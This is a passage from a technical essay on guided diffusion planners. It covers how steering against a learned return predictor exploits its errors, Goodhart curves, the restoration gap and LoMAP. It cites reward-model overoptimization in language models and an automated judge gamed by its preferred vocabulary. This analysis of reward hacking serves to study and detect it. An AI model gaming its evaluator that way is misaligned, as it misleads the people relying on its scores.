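| 6 | 5.75 | −3.25 | 9 | 0.88 |

At a scale of 2, steering works well even though the prediction is too high. At 4, the plans are no better than unguided ones, and at 6 they are much worse, while the predicted return keeps climbing. The last column shows what happens if the planner steers with $J$ itself. The true return then rises towards its maximum of 1, so a large scale is harmful here only because the guide is wrong. (At a scale of 2, the faulty guide actually earns slightly more than the perfect one, because its slope never flattens and it pushes harder.)

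The sampler does not cause the problem either, because the guidance gap is zero when the data are normal and the guide is linear. A more flexible network would fit the curve well where recordings are plentiful, but training would hardly constrain its predictions for $x$ above 4, where only about 3 in 100,000 recordings fall.

A general formula shows when the true return starts to fall. Let $\mathbb{E}_\alpha$, $\mathrm{Var}_\alpha$ and $\mathrm{Cov}_\alpha$ refer to plans from the distribution tilted by $\exp(\alpha \hat J)$. Differentiating the averages with respect to the scale gives

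$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_\alpha[\hat J] = \mathrm{Var}_\alpha(\hat J), \qquad \frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_\alpha[J] = \mathrm{Cov}_\alpha(\hat J, J).$$

A variance is never negative, so a larger scale never lowers the average predicted return. It does lower the true return once predicted and true return are negatively correlated among the steered plans. In the example, their correlation is 0.94 in the recordings, 0 at a scale of 2, and −0.94 at a scale of 4. Accuracy on held-out recordings therefore indicates only how the true return changes when the scale is near zero.

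Guided diffusion models for molecules show the same pattern. *Stein Diffusion Guidance* (2025) reports that reward models, trained on a finite set of clean examples, often overestimate the reward of samples unlike their training data. It also found that, without a correction, guided generation produced molecules whose predicted rewards were inflated. These molecules were often unrealistic and scored low on drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. For planners, *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists distributional shift, where generated plans no longer resemble the training data, as a known limitation of guided sampling.

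### What adds optimization pressure

The guidance scale is the most obvious source of pressure. In the worked example, doubling it quadruples the gap. In *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance from a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, Zhao and Schwing (2026) guided one diffusion model with two classifiers, one linear and one nonlinear, on one-dimensional data with classes near 1 and −1. The samples followed very different paths under the two classifiers, even though they started from the same noise. Larger scales pushed the samples further from the classifier's boundary between the classes, wherever that boundary was.

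No single guidance scale is safe for every task. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (Jeon, Min and Park, 2025) studies maze tasks in which the agent has to collect gold on its way. The best scale differed between tasks in the same maze, depending on how far the gold lay from the route the unguided planner would take. The planner misses the gold if the scale is too low, and can produce a path the agent cannot follow if it is too high.

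Extra gradient steps strengthen the guidance without changing the stated scale. With a linear guide, two steps per denoising step push a plan exactly as far as one step at twice the scale. In the worked example, a planner that took two steps at a nominal scale of 2 would behave as if the scale were 4 and lose its whole gain in true return. Hugging Face's Diffuser example takes two steps by default, which matters when comparing its scale with that of another implementation. With a curved guide, the gradient also changes after the first step, so the second step can follow a narrow peak more closely.

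Ranking several candidates by predicted return adds a further round of optimization. If the planner draws ten plans at a scale of 2 and keeps the one with the highest prediction, the average $x$ rises from 2 to about 3.54. The predicted return rises from 1.75 to 3.29, but the true return falls from 0.75 to 0.32. Ranking is not harmful in itself, since keeping the top-ranked of ten unguided plans, using the same guide to rank them, would give a true return of 0.86, which is higher than guidance alone achieves at any scale.

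Replanning has mixed effects. In Boney and colleagues' planners, exploitation accumulated from one search to the next. A diffusion planner that reuses a plan adds noise to it and denoises it again, so the prior can correct it. With an exact sampler and a fixed starting state, repeating this process would leave the distribution of plans unchanged. But the agent acts between plans, and if steering leads it into unfamiliar states, the next plan has to start there, where both the prior and the guide are less reliable. Still, replanning lets the agent respond when an action does not have the predicted result.

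Kim (2026) notes in *VaLoP* that estimates of the value gradient are least accurate at high noise, when the sampler settles the coarse structure of the result. This applies both to learned value models and to gradients taken through a one-step estimate of the clean sample. For a planner, the coarse structure could be which way to go around an obstacle. A bad gradient at that stage can send the plan down the wrong route, and later gradients may then only refine it. As a remedy, Kim evaluates the reward at a less noisy point further along the denoising process and carries the gradient back from there.

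### Small changes that fool the guide

In the worked example, exploitation makes the robot run too fast. A guide can also have fine-scale errors, where tiny changes to a plan raise the predicted return but barely affect the behaviour. An adversarial gradient is one that points towards such changes.

A return predictor is easier to exploit when plans are large. Suppose a plan contains 2,304 numbers, as in the largest maze, and the predictor is correct except for a ripple of $0.01\sin(1000x)$ in each number $x$. If the ripples are unrelated in the recordings, they mostly cancel, and the total error is typically about 0.34. But the slope of each ripple can be as large as 10, so the ripples can dominate the gradient. Moving every number to the nearest crest changes each one by less than 0.0032 and raises the predicted return to about 23 above the true return.

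Ordinary training gives little protection because it rewards correct outputs, not correct gradients. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) cites a proof that a classifier's gradients can be changed arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy, and extends it to classifiers trained on noisy images. A return predictor can have a similar problem, as the ripple adds little to its average error but greatly changes its gradient.

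Training on noisy inputs helps, because noise blurs fine detail. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, prove that if a loss never exceeds $C$, averaging it over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ gives a function whose slope is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}} \approx \frac{0.8\,C}{\sigma}.$$

The limit rises from $0.8C$ when $\sigma = 1$ to $80C$ when $\sigma = 0.01$, so the protection weakens as the plan becomes clean. The limit also applies only to the ideal averaged function. A trained network approximates this function and can have ripples of its own.

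Shen and colleagues studied "training-free" guidance, which applies a network trained on clean images to the diffusion model's estimate of the clean image. In one test, they steered an image model towards the class "indigo bird" with a standard classifier and recorded the classifier's loss at every step. The loss fluctuated at first and then dropped quickly. It also became low in a case where the guidance had failed, so a low loss did not show that the guidance had worked.

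They then removed the diffusion model and applied 1,000 gradient steps to images that started as random backgrounds. Gradients from a classifier trained on noisy images produced pictures that resembled the target birds, while gradients from the classifier trained on clean images produced nothing recognizable. Averaging the clean-image classifier's gradient over ten random alterations of the image, such as shifts and changes of colour, brought back the target's colour and shape.

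This work also bears on whether guidance is a form of optimization. Shen and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, a gradient step of suitable size always lowers the guidance loss. The loss keeps falling at a steady rate if the denoising between steps does not undo too much of this reduction. Because training-free guidance does not follow the exact guide, they use this result to explain its success.

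Kawar and colleagues tried to make the guiding classifier harder to fool. They added noise to training images, altered them with an adversarial attack that stopped as soon as the classifier mislabeled them, and trained the classifier to label the results correctly. On 128 × 128 images, a standard measure of image quality (lower is better) was 5.91 without guidance, 2.97 with the ordinary noise-trained classifier and 2.85 with the robust one. Human raters also preferred the images guided by the robust classifier. Their ratings matter because the quality measure relies on an image network, so classifier gradients might improve the score without improving the images.

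Most of the improvement came from ordinary guidance, so adversarial gradients do not ruin a guide trained on noisy inputs. Diffuser's guide is trained this way and should be less vulnerable than a network trained only on clean trajectories.

A change that raises a plan's score without changing or improving the behaviour isn't dangerous in itself, but it can do indirect harm. It can make the ranking of candidates meaningless if the winner is simply the plan whose score was raised most by such changes. Small, inconsistent changes to the planned states can also make the plan infeasible.

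Hand-written rewards largely avoid the problem. Shen and colleagues guided a model of human movement with formulas for reaching a target and avoiding obstacles. They left out the random alterations because no neural network computed the guidance.

### Optimism about chance

Even with a perfect guide, a planner can predict a higher return than it achieves, because the tilted distribution favours lucky outcomes. Suppose a gamble returns 2 or −2 with equal probability, and a safe action always returns 0.5. The prior chooses each action half the time. The gamble's average return is 0, so the safe action is better.

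Exact conditioning at a scale of 1 gives the gamble a weight of $(e^2 + e^{-2})/2 \approx 3.76$ and the safe action a weight of $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$. The share of plans with the gamble is therefore

$$\frac{3.76}{3.76 + 1.65} \approx 70\%.$$

In 98% of these plans, the gamble yields 2. The average predicted return over all steered plans is 1.49. When the agent carries them out, the gamble wins only half the time, and the average executed return is 0.15, compared with 0.25 without guidance. At a scale of 2, the share of gambles rises to 91%.

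As with exploitation, the predicted return rises and the executed return falls, but here the guide's prediction is correct, because a plan in which the gamble wins does have a return of 2. The shortfall comes from the risk-seeking that Levine described.

Running the same actions many times can distinguish the two problems. If the gamble is the cause, the return will match the prediction whenever events unfold as in the plan, but if the guide is wrong, the return will fall short even then. The problems also need different remedies. More accurate returns for complete trajectories would not reduce the preference for the gamble, but a critic that estimates each action's average return would. It assigns 0 to the gamble and 0.5 to the safe action, so conditioning on its values would select the gamble only 38% of the time.

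The value model in *RS-Diffuser* (2026) predicts a set of quantiles of the return rather than a single average. The 10% quantile, for example, is the return that 10% of outcomes fall below. For the gamble, it is −2, so a cautious designer who used it to guide the planner would strongly prefer the safe action. This works only if the quantiles cover outcomes that the plan does not already specify. If the plan being evaluated already includes the win, every quantile is 2.

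### When more optimization makes results worse

Researchers have measured this kind of failure most systematically in language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimized language models against the smaller reward models, the score from the gold model first rose and then fell.

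They describe the curves in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-$n$ selection, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the gain in gold score was close to

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

and for reinforcement learning it was close to

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully with $n$ up to 60,000.

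The steered plans in the worked example follow the best-of-$n$ formula exactly. Their divergence from the prior is $\alpha^2/2$, so $d = \alpha/\sqrt{2}$, and their gain in true return over unguided plans is

$$\alpha - \frac{\alpha^2}{4} = d\left(\sqrt{2} - \frac{d}{2}\right).$$

The agreement shows that a guide that fails to capture a bend in the true return is enough to produce a smooth rise and fall. Real planners may still follow a different curve.

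In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models and more training data led to better gold scores. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-$n$ both to achieve the same gain and to overoptimize. A planner's distance from its prior is therefore not enough to tell how much it has exploited its guide. Wahi (2026) argues more generally in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a method can move far in directions where the evaluator is accurate, or move only slightly and still land on an error.

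A score can exceed the true result even when more optimization would still help. Gao and colleagues also consider a reward model whose errors are random noise, unrelated to the true reward. If the noise and the true reward are both normally distributed, the real fraction of the predicted gain equals the variance of the true reward divided by the sum of the two variances. When the noise variance is a quarter of the true reward's variance, 80% of the predicted gain is real, and more optimization keeps helping. The true reward declines only if the errors grow in the direction of the search or have some other structure.

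In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how common the decline is in small artificial environments such as grids and trees. They created pairs of true and substitute rewards, optimized the substitute with increasing strength, and measured the true return. One of their methods chose actions in proportion to the exponential of their value, as tilting does with plans. The true return peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the rewards, none of which was a learned predictor, so it doesn't estimate how often the decline occurs in diffusion planners. But it shows that optimizing an imperfect reward often causes no decline.

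Their explanation is geometric. If each policy is represented by how often it takes each action in each state, the set of possible policies has flat faces and corners. An optimizer moves in the direction that increases the substitute reward until it reaches the boundary of this set, then moves along the boundary. At first, raising the substitute reward usually raises the true reward too. After the optimizer turns at the boundary, the only way to keep raising the substitute reward may lower the true reward.

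Wahi describes four possible curves, following a 2025 analysis of selection by Khalaf and colleagues: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. Each can occur in a guided planner. A guide that overestimates every plan by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so steering keeps helping. The speed example produces a rise followed by a fall. The decline is immediate in the short-plan example of Foffano and colleagues, where the guide leaves out a large reward just after the plan ends, so even weak steering favours the worse action. A decline followed by improvement can occur if the guide overestimates some fairly common bad plans but scores a rare, excellent plan even higher.

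Which curve applies cannot be determined from the score alone. Wahi reports a production system in which changing a language model's prompt raised an automated judge's acceptance rate for its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects had not changed.

### Does searching for high ratings find errors?

Some AI alignment researchers object to designs in which one part of a system searches for the plan that another part, the evaluator, will rate highest. The search succeeds only if no bad plan is rated higher than the best good one. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so the evaluator would have to be right about an enormous number of cases that its designers never considered. If it is wrong about any of them, a strong enough search will find the error. In their view,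 a smarter or additional evaluator does not solve the problem, because the search still selects plans for their ratings rather than for what the ratings should measure.

The objection applies to a system whose whole search aims for high ratings, not to every use of ratings. A person who thinks of a few plans and chooses the one that seems best may make a mistake, but has not searched through every possible plan for the one most likely to be overrated.

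The diffusion prior can limit the search, since a plan with an overestimated return becomes likely only if the overestimate outweighs the plan's rarity under the prior. But a guided planner still changes each proposal in the direction that raises its predicted return, rather than only rating finished proposals.

How well this reply works depends on the scale. Suppose faulty plans make up one millionth of the prior, and the guide overestimates their return by 5. To keep the example simple, let every plan have a true return of 0, and let the guide be right about all the others. Tilting multiplies the weight of the faulty plans by $e^{5\alpha}$:

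| Guidance scale $\alpha$ | Share of faulty plans |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.015% |
| 2 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 4 | 99.8% |

The prior gives good protection at a scale of 1 and almost none at 4. The protection drops abruptly between them, so a designer who tests a planner at a scale of 2 and sees few problems could easily raise the scale too far.

The learned prior guards against errors in the return predictor only if it gives faulty plans a low probability. But the diffusion model is least reliable where training data is sparse, which is also where the return predictor is likely to make its largest errors. A strong prior can also rule out good plans. Jeon and colleagues note that diffusion planners tend to stay with familiar routes and can miss a distant goal with a higher reward. Raising the guidance scale to reach such a goal also weakens the prior's protection against the predictor's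 errors.

Even at a fixed divergence from the prior, how much a planner can exploit its guide depends on the size of the guide's rarest errors. An error has a heavy tail if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the guide overestimates a plan by more than $M$ with probability $1/M^2$, and a planner samples from the prior 99.9% of the time and otherwise picks a plan that the guide overestimates by more than a million. The guide overestimates those plans by two million on average, so the average predicted return rises by about 2,000, but the KL divergence from the prior is only about 0.02. The true return hardly changes, because nearly all the plans are the same as before. If the probability were $e^{-M}$ instead, which is a light tail, the planner's divergence would be about 1,000.

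*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the learned reward used to train a language model has heavy-tailed errors, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high learned reward with no more real benefit than the original model, despite a KL penalty. The paper also proves that with light-tailed errors, weakening the penalty lets the best policies achieve arbitrarily high real benefit.

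Light tails do not protect every planner, however. In the speed example, the probability of an overestimate larger than $M$ falls roughly as $e^{-2M}$, which is a light tail, but strong steering still makes the plans worse. The error in that example depends on the plan's speed, and the true return cannot exceed 1. The reassuring result must therefore rely on further conditions, such as errors unrelated to the true return.

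Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models for language and found them consistent with light-tailed errors, though they warn that future sources of reward may differ. They did not measure return predictors for robots. A predictor's output on recorded trajectories is weak evidence about its largest errors, because the steered plans may lie outside the recordings.

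## Checking guided plans for exploitation and infeasibility

A low executed return can have several causes. The trajectory prior may have produced a plan that is infeasible in the environment, the guide may have overestimated the plan's return, or the plan may have depended on favorable random outcomes. A designer with a simulator can distinguish these causes by varying only the guidance strength.

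### A checking procedure

The first runs should use a guidance scale of zero and a single plan per decision. The resulting plans come from the prior alone, so the guide cannot have caused their faults. The designer still scores them with the guide, but only to measure how accurate the guide's predictions are before any steering.

A prior can produce infeasible plans even without guidance. *Resisting Stochastic Risks in Diffusion Planners with the Trajectory Aggregation Tree* (Feng, Gu et al., 2024) shows 64 plans that Diffuser generated for one maze problem without return guidance. Five of them (8%) contain impossible moves such as crossing a wall, though with only 64 plans the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 17%. A designer needs about 250 plans at each guidance setting to tell reliably whether guidance doubles such a rate.

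Next, the designer raises the guidance scale in steps, from below the usual value to well above it. The range has to be wide because faults can appear abruptly, as in the earlier example of a guide that overrated one plan in a million.

A separate series of runs keeps the guidance scale at zero and raises the number of candidates, say from 1 to 64, selecting the plan the guide scores highest. Ranking uses the guide only on plans the prior has produced, whereas a gradient can push a plan somewhere the prior would almost never go. If ranking helps and the gradient hurts, the guide is probably reliable on plans typical of the prior and unreliable on others.

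Published sweeps over the guidance scale usually serve to choose a setting, which takes fewer values than finding where the executed return stops rising. For example, *Optimization and Generation in Aerodynamics Inverse Design* (2026) compares guidance methods for a Diffuser-style planner on the D4RL locomotion tasks but tests only two scales, 0.1 and 1, which are too few to locate that point.

At each setting, the designer compares predicted return with executed return. In the example of the running robot, the gap between them grew as the scale rose. Diffuser replans after every action in the locomotion tasks, so an episode's return is not the return of any single plan. To measure a plan's executed return, the designer has to save the simulator's state, carry out the whole plan from there, and add up the rewards with the same horizon, discount and units as in the guide's training. The guide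 should score the finished plan, since some implementations rank candidates by scores computed before the last denoising step.

If the designer has a formula for the reward, applying it to the planned states and actions helps locate the error. Suppose the guide predicts a return of 100 for a plan, the formula gives 92, and carrying out the plan earns 60. The guide overestimated the return of the plan as written by 8, and the other 32 were lost because events did not follow the plan.

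A second guide, trained from a different random start and preferably on different recordings, then scores the same plans. It must not steer or rank them, because the planner would then favor plans that exploit its errors too. If a plan exploits fine ripples in the first guide, as in the earlier example, the second guide's different ripples would mostly cancel on that plan, so the second guide would score it about 23 lower.

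The guides can agree and still be wrong, though. In the running example, straight lines fitted separately to the two halves of the recordings would have almost the same slope, and both would overrate very fast plans, an error that only executing the plans would reveal.

If the designer knows the environment's rules, a program can test feasibility directly. In a maze, it checks whether the line between each pair of consecutive positions crosses a wall. For a simulated robot, it sets the simulator to each planned state, applies the planned action, and measures how far the result is from the next planned state. Testing each step separately also shows which steps are infeasible.

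Finally, if the environment is random, the designer carries out the same actions many times from the same start. The results of all these runs point to different causes:

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Infeasible plans are already common at scale zero | Error in the prior |
| Infeasible plans are rare at scale zero but become common as the scale rises | Guidance strong enough to push plans away from the data |
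| The first guide's scores rise with the scale, but the second guide's scores and the executed return do not | Errors peculiar to the first guide |
| Both guides' scores rise while the executed return falls, even when events follow the plan | Errors that both guides learned from the data |
| The executed return matches the prediction when events follow the plan, but is lower on average | Optimism about chance |
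| The predicted return is too high by the same amount at every scale | A constant bias, which does not affect steering |

Several causes can operate at once, and the second row does not show whether the guide is wrong. For example, a plan that passes through a wall may earn exactly the predicted return when scored as written. The guide has then scored the plan correctly, and the problem is that guidance has outweighed the prior.

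### Published comparisons of predicted and executed return

Few studies of diffusion planners seem to plot predicted return against executed return. They usually report tables of executed scores, which can show that one method beats another but not whether a planner's predicted return was much higher than its executed return.

The clearest plot comes from the older kind of planner, which optimizes against a learned dynamics model. Boney and colleagues trained such models for five episodes, then compared each model's predicted rewards for an optimized plan with the rewards the plan earned. In Cartpole, a simple balancing task, the two agreed with every optimizer used. On Half-cheetah, which has more action dimensions, Adam clearly exploited the model, and the cross-entropy method did so to a lesser extent. A planner that passes this check on an easy task may therefore fail it on a harder one.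 Tian, Wen and Li's tests of newer world models, described earlier, also come close to providing such a plot.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Diffusion Planning with Temporal Diffusion*, use a related comparison to decide when a return-guided diffusion planner should replan. The planner refines its previous plan with a few denoising steps instead of starting again at every timestep, and makes a new plan only when the old one no longer matches reality. To check this, it compares the value predicted at one step with the reward it then receives plus the value predicted at the next step.

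This test detects surprises but misses a constant overestimate. Suppose the true remaining return is 10 and the guide always adds 5, so it predicts 15. After a reward of 1, the true remaining return is 9 and the guide predicts 14. The reward and the new prediction add up to the earlier prediction of 15, even though both predictions are too high.

### The restoration gap

A designer often has no explicit rule for feasibility. It is easy to test whether a path crosses a wall, but much harder to write down every way in which a robot arm's plan can violate physics. Lee, Kim and Choi (2023), in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, propose a test that needs only the diffusion model. It adds noise to a finished plan, denoises the result with the prior alone, and measures how far the plan has moved:

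$$\text{restoration gap}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\left\|\tau - \text{restore}(\tau + \sigma\epsilon)\right\|\right].$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise, $\sigma$ sets its strength, and "restore" is the denoising process. The average is over ten noise draws in the mazes and 64 in locomotion. Since the model was trained to denoise recorded behaviour, it should return a normal plan to something close to its original form. Its training data contained little or nothing like an infeasible plan, so it tends to turn one into a different plan.

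A one-number plan makes clearer what this measures. Let the prior be a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and add noise with a standard deviation of 1. With exact denoising, the average squared distance between the original plan $x$ and the restored plan is

$$\frac{x^2}{4} + \frac{3}{4}.$$

The typical distance, the square root of this, is 0.87 for a plan at the centre of the data, 1.32 at $x = 2$, and 2.18 at $x = 4$. It is never zero, because restoration is random, and it grows as the plan becomes more unusual. With much stronger noise, the restored plan is effectively a fresh sample from the prior.

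This suggests that the restoration gap mainly measures how unusual a plan is. A rare but good shortcut would also have a large gap. A common kind of plan that the return predictor overrates would have a small one, so a small gap doesn't rule out exploitation of the guide.

Lee and colleagues tested the measure in the large maze, where they labelled plans that passed through walls as artifacts and the others as normal. The artifacts had larger restoration gaps, and this measure separated the two groups more clearly than two alternative scores, which compare a plan with its nearest neighbours among 30,000 real samples. The plans with the largest gaps also performed worst. But they show the separation only in histograms and give no error rates for a chosen threshold, so it is unclear how many good plans a practical filter would reject.

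Lee and colleagues also tried a discriminator, a network trained to tell real trajectories from generated ones, but it separated artifacts from normal plans less well than the restoration gap did. They suggest that the discriminator's output depends mainly on individual transitions, while the restoration gap depends on the whole plan.

There are only visual examples for the other environments. HalfCheetah plans with large gaps tend to have unstable landings. In block-stacking plans with large gaps, the robot arm may jump instantly to a new position or grasp a block underneath others.

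### What the error bound assumes

Lee and colleagues prove that a suitable threshold on the restoration gap limits both false alarms and missed artifacts. The proof assumes that the diffusion model's score (its log-density gradient) has a length of at most $C$ on every normal plan and at least $C + \Delta$ on every artifact. For plans with $d$ numbers, both error rates are then at most $2\delta$, provided that

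$$\Delta \geq \frac{2\sqrt d + 2\sqrt{d + 2\sqrt{-d\log\delta} - 2\log\delta}}{\sigma}.$$

The assumption already largely separates the two groups, because it requires the diffusion model's score to be longer for every artifact than for any normal plan, by a wide margin $\Delta$. A plan in the largest maze has 2,304 numbers, so limiting both error rates to 2% requires $\Delta$ to be at least $196/\sigma$. For comparison, noise alone typically gives a score a length of about $48/\sigma$. Lee and colleagues do not report measuring whether their model meets this condition.

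The proof has two further weaknesses. It evaluates the score at the original plan throughout the restoration, whereas the real sampler evaluates it at a noisy plan that changes at every step. It also assumes that large score vectors add up to a large total movement, but vectors pointing in different directions can cancel. The experiments therefore support the restoration gap more than the theorem does.

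### Using the gap as a second guide

Measuring a restoration gap takes several denoising runs per plan, which is too slow to repeat at every step of planning. Lee and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict the gap. They first generated 500,000 plans with Diffuser, which took 30 to 50 hours on one GPU. Training the predictor on noisy versions of these plans took another 5 to 8 hours. The predictor's lower layers are copied from Diffuser and stay fixed during training.

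The planner then follows the gradient of predicted return and moves against the gradient of predicted gap. With $J_\phi$ as the return predictor and $G_\psi$ as the gap predictor, the direction added to the prior's score is

$$\alpha\left(\nabla J_\phi - \beta\,\nabla G_\psi\right).$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the overall strength of the guidance, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the predicted gap. Lee and colleagues call this method restoration gap guidance. A later version adds a regularizer that limits exploitation of the gap predictor. They report these scores:

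| Task | Diffuser | Gap guidance | With regularizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, fixed goal | 123.5 | 135.4 | 143.9 |
| Large maze, random goals | 141.2 | 148.3 | 150.9 |
| Medium maze, fixed goal | 129.8 | 131.8 | 132.1 |
| Block stacking, any order | 53.3 | 63.3 | 65.3 |
| Block stacking, given order | 44.3 | 53.0 | 56.7 |
| Locomotion, average of nine datasets | 75.3 | 81.2 | 81.6 |

The gains are largest in the large maze and in block stacking, where infeasible plans are a bigger problem. In the large maze with a fixed goal, guiding with the discriminator raised the score only to 127.0, and the two nearest-neighbour measures gave scores of 126.9 and 128.9.

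The locomotion gain depends on which Diffuser results are used as the baseline. Lee and colleagues list an average of 75.3 for Diffuser, but Janner and colleagues' results, tabulated earlier, average 77.5. Against those results, gap guidance gains 3.7 points instead of 5.9, though it is then ahead on all nine datasets.

The planner also needed tuning in the environment. Lee and colleagues searched over the guidance weights with 10 to 15 evaluation episodes, so they chose the settings partly based on executed returns. In the paper introducing their later method, Lee and Choi describe restoration gap guidance as relying on finely tuned guidance steps.

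### The planner exploits the gap predictor

In the most telling experiment, Lee and colleagues increased the planning budget, their term for the amount of computation used in planning. Without the regularizer, a larger budget produced adversarial plans and lowered the score in the large maze. Planners that optimized against learned dynamics models had also become worse with more computation.

Their graph measures the budget as a number of plans, from one to nine, but neither the text nor the appendix explains how the planner uses the extra plans. It may generate several candidates and execute the one with the best predicted score. If so, the fall follows the same pattern as in the running example, where ranking guided plans lowered their true return. Or the budget may be the number of successive plans within an episode, and the harm would then come from repeated steering.

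Lee and colleagues attribute the problem to errors in the gap predictor. A steered plan can have a low predicted gap because it is easy to restore, or because the predictor is wrong about it. They could have tested this directly by using the diffusion model to measure the restoration gap of steered plans and comparing it with the prediction. If the predicted gap fell while the measured gap rose, that would have been strong evidence for their explanation. The graph instead shows performance falling as the budget grows, which fits exploitation but is less direct evidence.

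Boney and colleagues anticipated this difficulty in 2019, warning that a network added to stop a planner from exploiting its model "will itself have weaknesses which planning will then exploit". They argued that their denoising autoencoder avoids the problem because it learns the gradient of the data's log-density directly. The gap predictor is trained only to predict a number, so training hardly constrains its gradient.

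The distinction is useful but does not fully cover what Boney and colleagues did. Their argument applies if the planner uses the autoencoder's output as the gradient. In their experiments, they instead penalized the squared difference between the cleaned and original plans and also differentiated through the autoencoder, because omitting that part of the gradient brought no benefit.

The remedy of Lee and colleagues uses an attribution map $M$, which estimates how much each transition in the plan contributes to the predicted gap. They reason that a sequence of transitions usually causes a large gap, so a map in which one transition dominates is suspicious. Their regularizer penalizes sharp changes along the map:

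$$\alpha\left(\nabla J_\phi - \beta\,\nabla G_\psi - \lambda\,\nabla\|\nabla M\|\right).$$

The planner outperformed the unregularized version throughout the experiment when $\lambda$ was positive. Three ways of computing the attribution map gave almost the same score in the large maze, between 142.7 and 143.9, so the result there does not depend on which one is used.

However, performance rises with $\lambda$ only at first and then declines. One possible reason is that some faults really are local, and a strong penalty on concentrated attribution maps could weaken the signal that identifies them. Lee and colleagues also use the maps to explain failures, where they correctly highlight single moves through walls or the motion that knocks over a tower.

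In locomotion, the regularizer raised the average by only 0.4 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that the gap predictor is easier to train there because the plans are shorter, at most 32 steps compared with 384 in the large maze. Frequent replanning may also help. The experiment with different budgets covers only the large maze and at most nine plans, so it does not show whether the regularizer would still work under a much stronger search.

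### Faults of the prior and faults of the guide

The wall-crossing plans in this study show that the prior itself sometimes produces infeasible plans, not that planners exploit return predictors. Lee and colleagues generated the plans with a fixed start and goal, and Feng and colleagues state that Diffuser uses no return guidance in these mazes. The fall in performance at larger budgets is a separate problem, in which the planner exploited the gap predictor.

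Attributing wall crossings to a return predictor would require comparing plans guided by it with plans sampled at guidance scale zero in the same maze. If crossings were much more common among the guided plans, the guidance would be responsible for the increase.

For locomotion and the ordered block-stacking task, Lee and colleagues combine the gap predictor with a guide for the task itself. The gap predictor could improve results by correcting faults in the prior or by restraining the task guide. Running it without the task guide would help separate the two effects, but they report no such test.

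The source of a fault also affects which remedies can work. To reduce the risk of a bad plan, Feng and colleagues merge many plans into a tree and choose the next step that the most plans share, giving more weight to the near future. In the large maze with a fixed goal, this raised Diffuser's score from 123.0 to 133.4. Their proof that merging helps assumes that faults occur independently in different plans and affect fewer than half of them. This assumption is reasonable for random faults of the prior, since each plan starts from its own noise. However, a faulty return predictor can push every plan towards the same mistake, so the most common next step may be wrong.

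## Keeping guided plans close to the data

When guidance makes plans worse, a designer can keep the reward gradient but limit where it moves the plans. The right limit depends on whether the problem comes from the guidance gap, a wrong prediction of the return (a guide error) or the diffusion model's tendency to produce infeasible plans (a prior error). Keeping plans close to the recordings can reduce the effects of the guidance gap and correct prior errors, but it helps much less when the guide overestimates the return of plans similar to the recorded ones.

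### Projecting plans onto nearby recordings

LoMAP, which Lee and Choi designed to counter the guidance gap, needs no additional training. After each guided denoising step, the planner does the following:

1. It estimates the clean plan behind the current sample, using the diffusion model's noise prediction: $\hat\tau^0 = (\tau^i - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\,\epsilon_\theta)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}$.
2. It finds the 5, 10 or 20 recorded trajectories most similar to this estimate.
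3. It adds noise to these recordings until they are as noisy as the current sample.
4. It applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the noisy recordings vary most, and keeps enough directions to account for 99% of the variation.
5. It removes every part of the sample that lies outside these directions. If they form the columns of a matrix $U$, the new sample is $UU^\top\tau^i$.

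Suppose a plan has two numbers, a displacement and a velocity, and is feasible only when they are equal. The recordings then lie along the line where the two are equal. If the guide pushes a plan from (1, 1) to (3, 1), the projection moves it to (2, 2), the closest point on the line. The plan is feasible again and keeps the part of the push that runs along the line.

In a real planner for HalfCheetah, a plan contains 736 numbers, while 20 recordings span at most 20 directions. Projecting onto them removes about 97% of the squared length of the sample's random noise, along with any infeasible push. The next denoising step then receives a much cleaner array than the diffusion model was trained to handle at that point. This should do most harm early on, when the array is mostly noise. Lee and Choi found that projecting only in the middle and late steps saves computation and can improve results.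 They explain this differently, suggesting that early estimates of the clean plan favour common behaviour and that the diffusion model's errors are largest at intermediate steps.

### Which fault the projection corrects

Lee and Choi counted wall crossings in the large maze. With 10 sampled plans per problem, Diffuser produced at least one crossing in 50% of problems, and LoMAP in 35%. With 30 plans per problem, Diffuser's rate rose to 66% and LoMAP's to 38%. If crossings were equally likely in every problem, tripling the number of plans would have raised LoMAP's rate to about 73%, so its remaining failures must be concentrated in certain problems. One possible cause is a wall with recorded routes on both sides, since the average of two such routes can run through the wall and the projection permits such averages.

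The planner in this test received only a start and a goal, with no reward gradient. The improvement therefore comes from correcting errors in the prior, although Lee and Choi motivate the method by the guidance gap.

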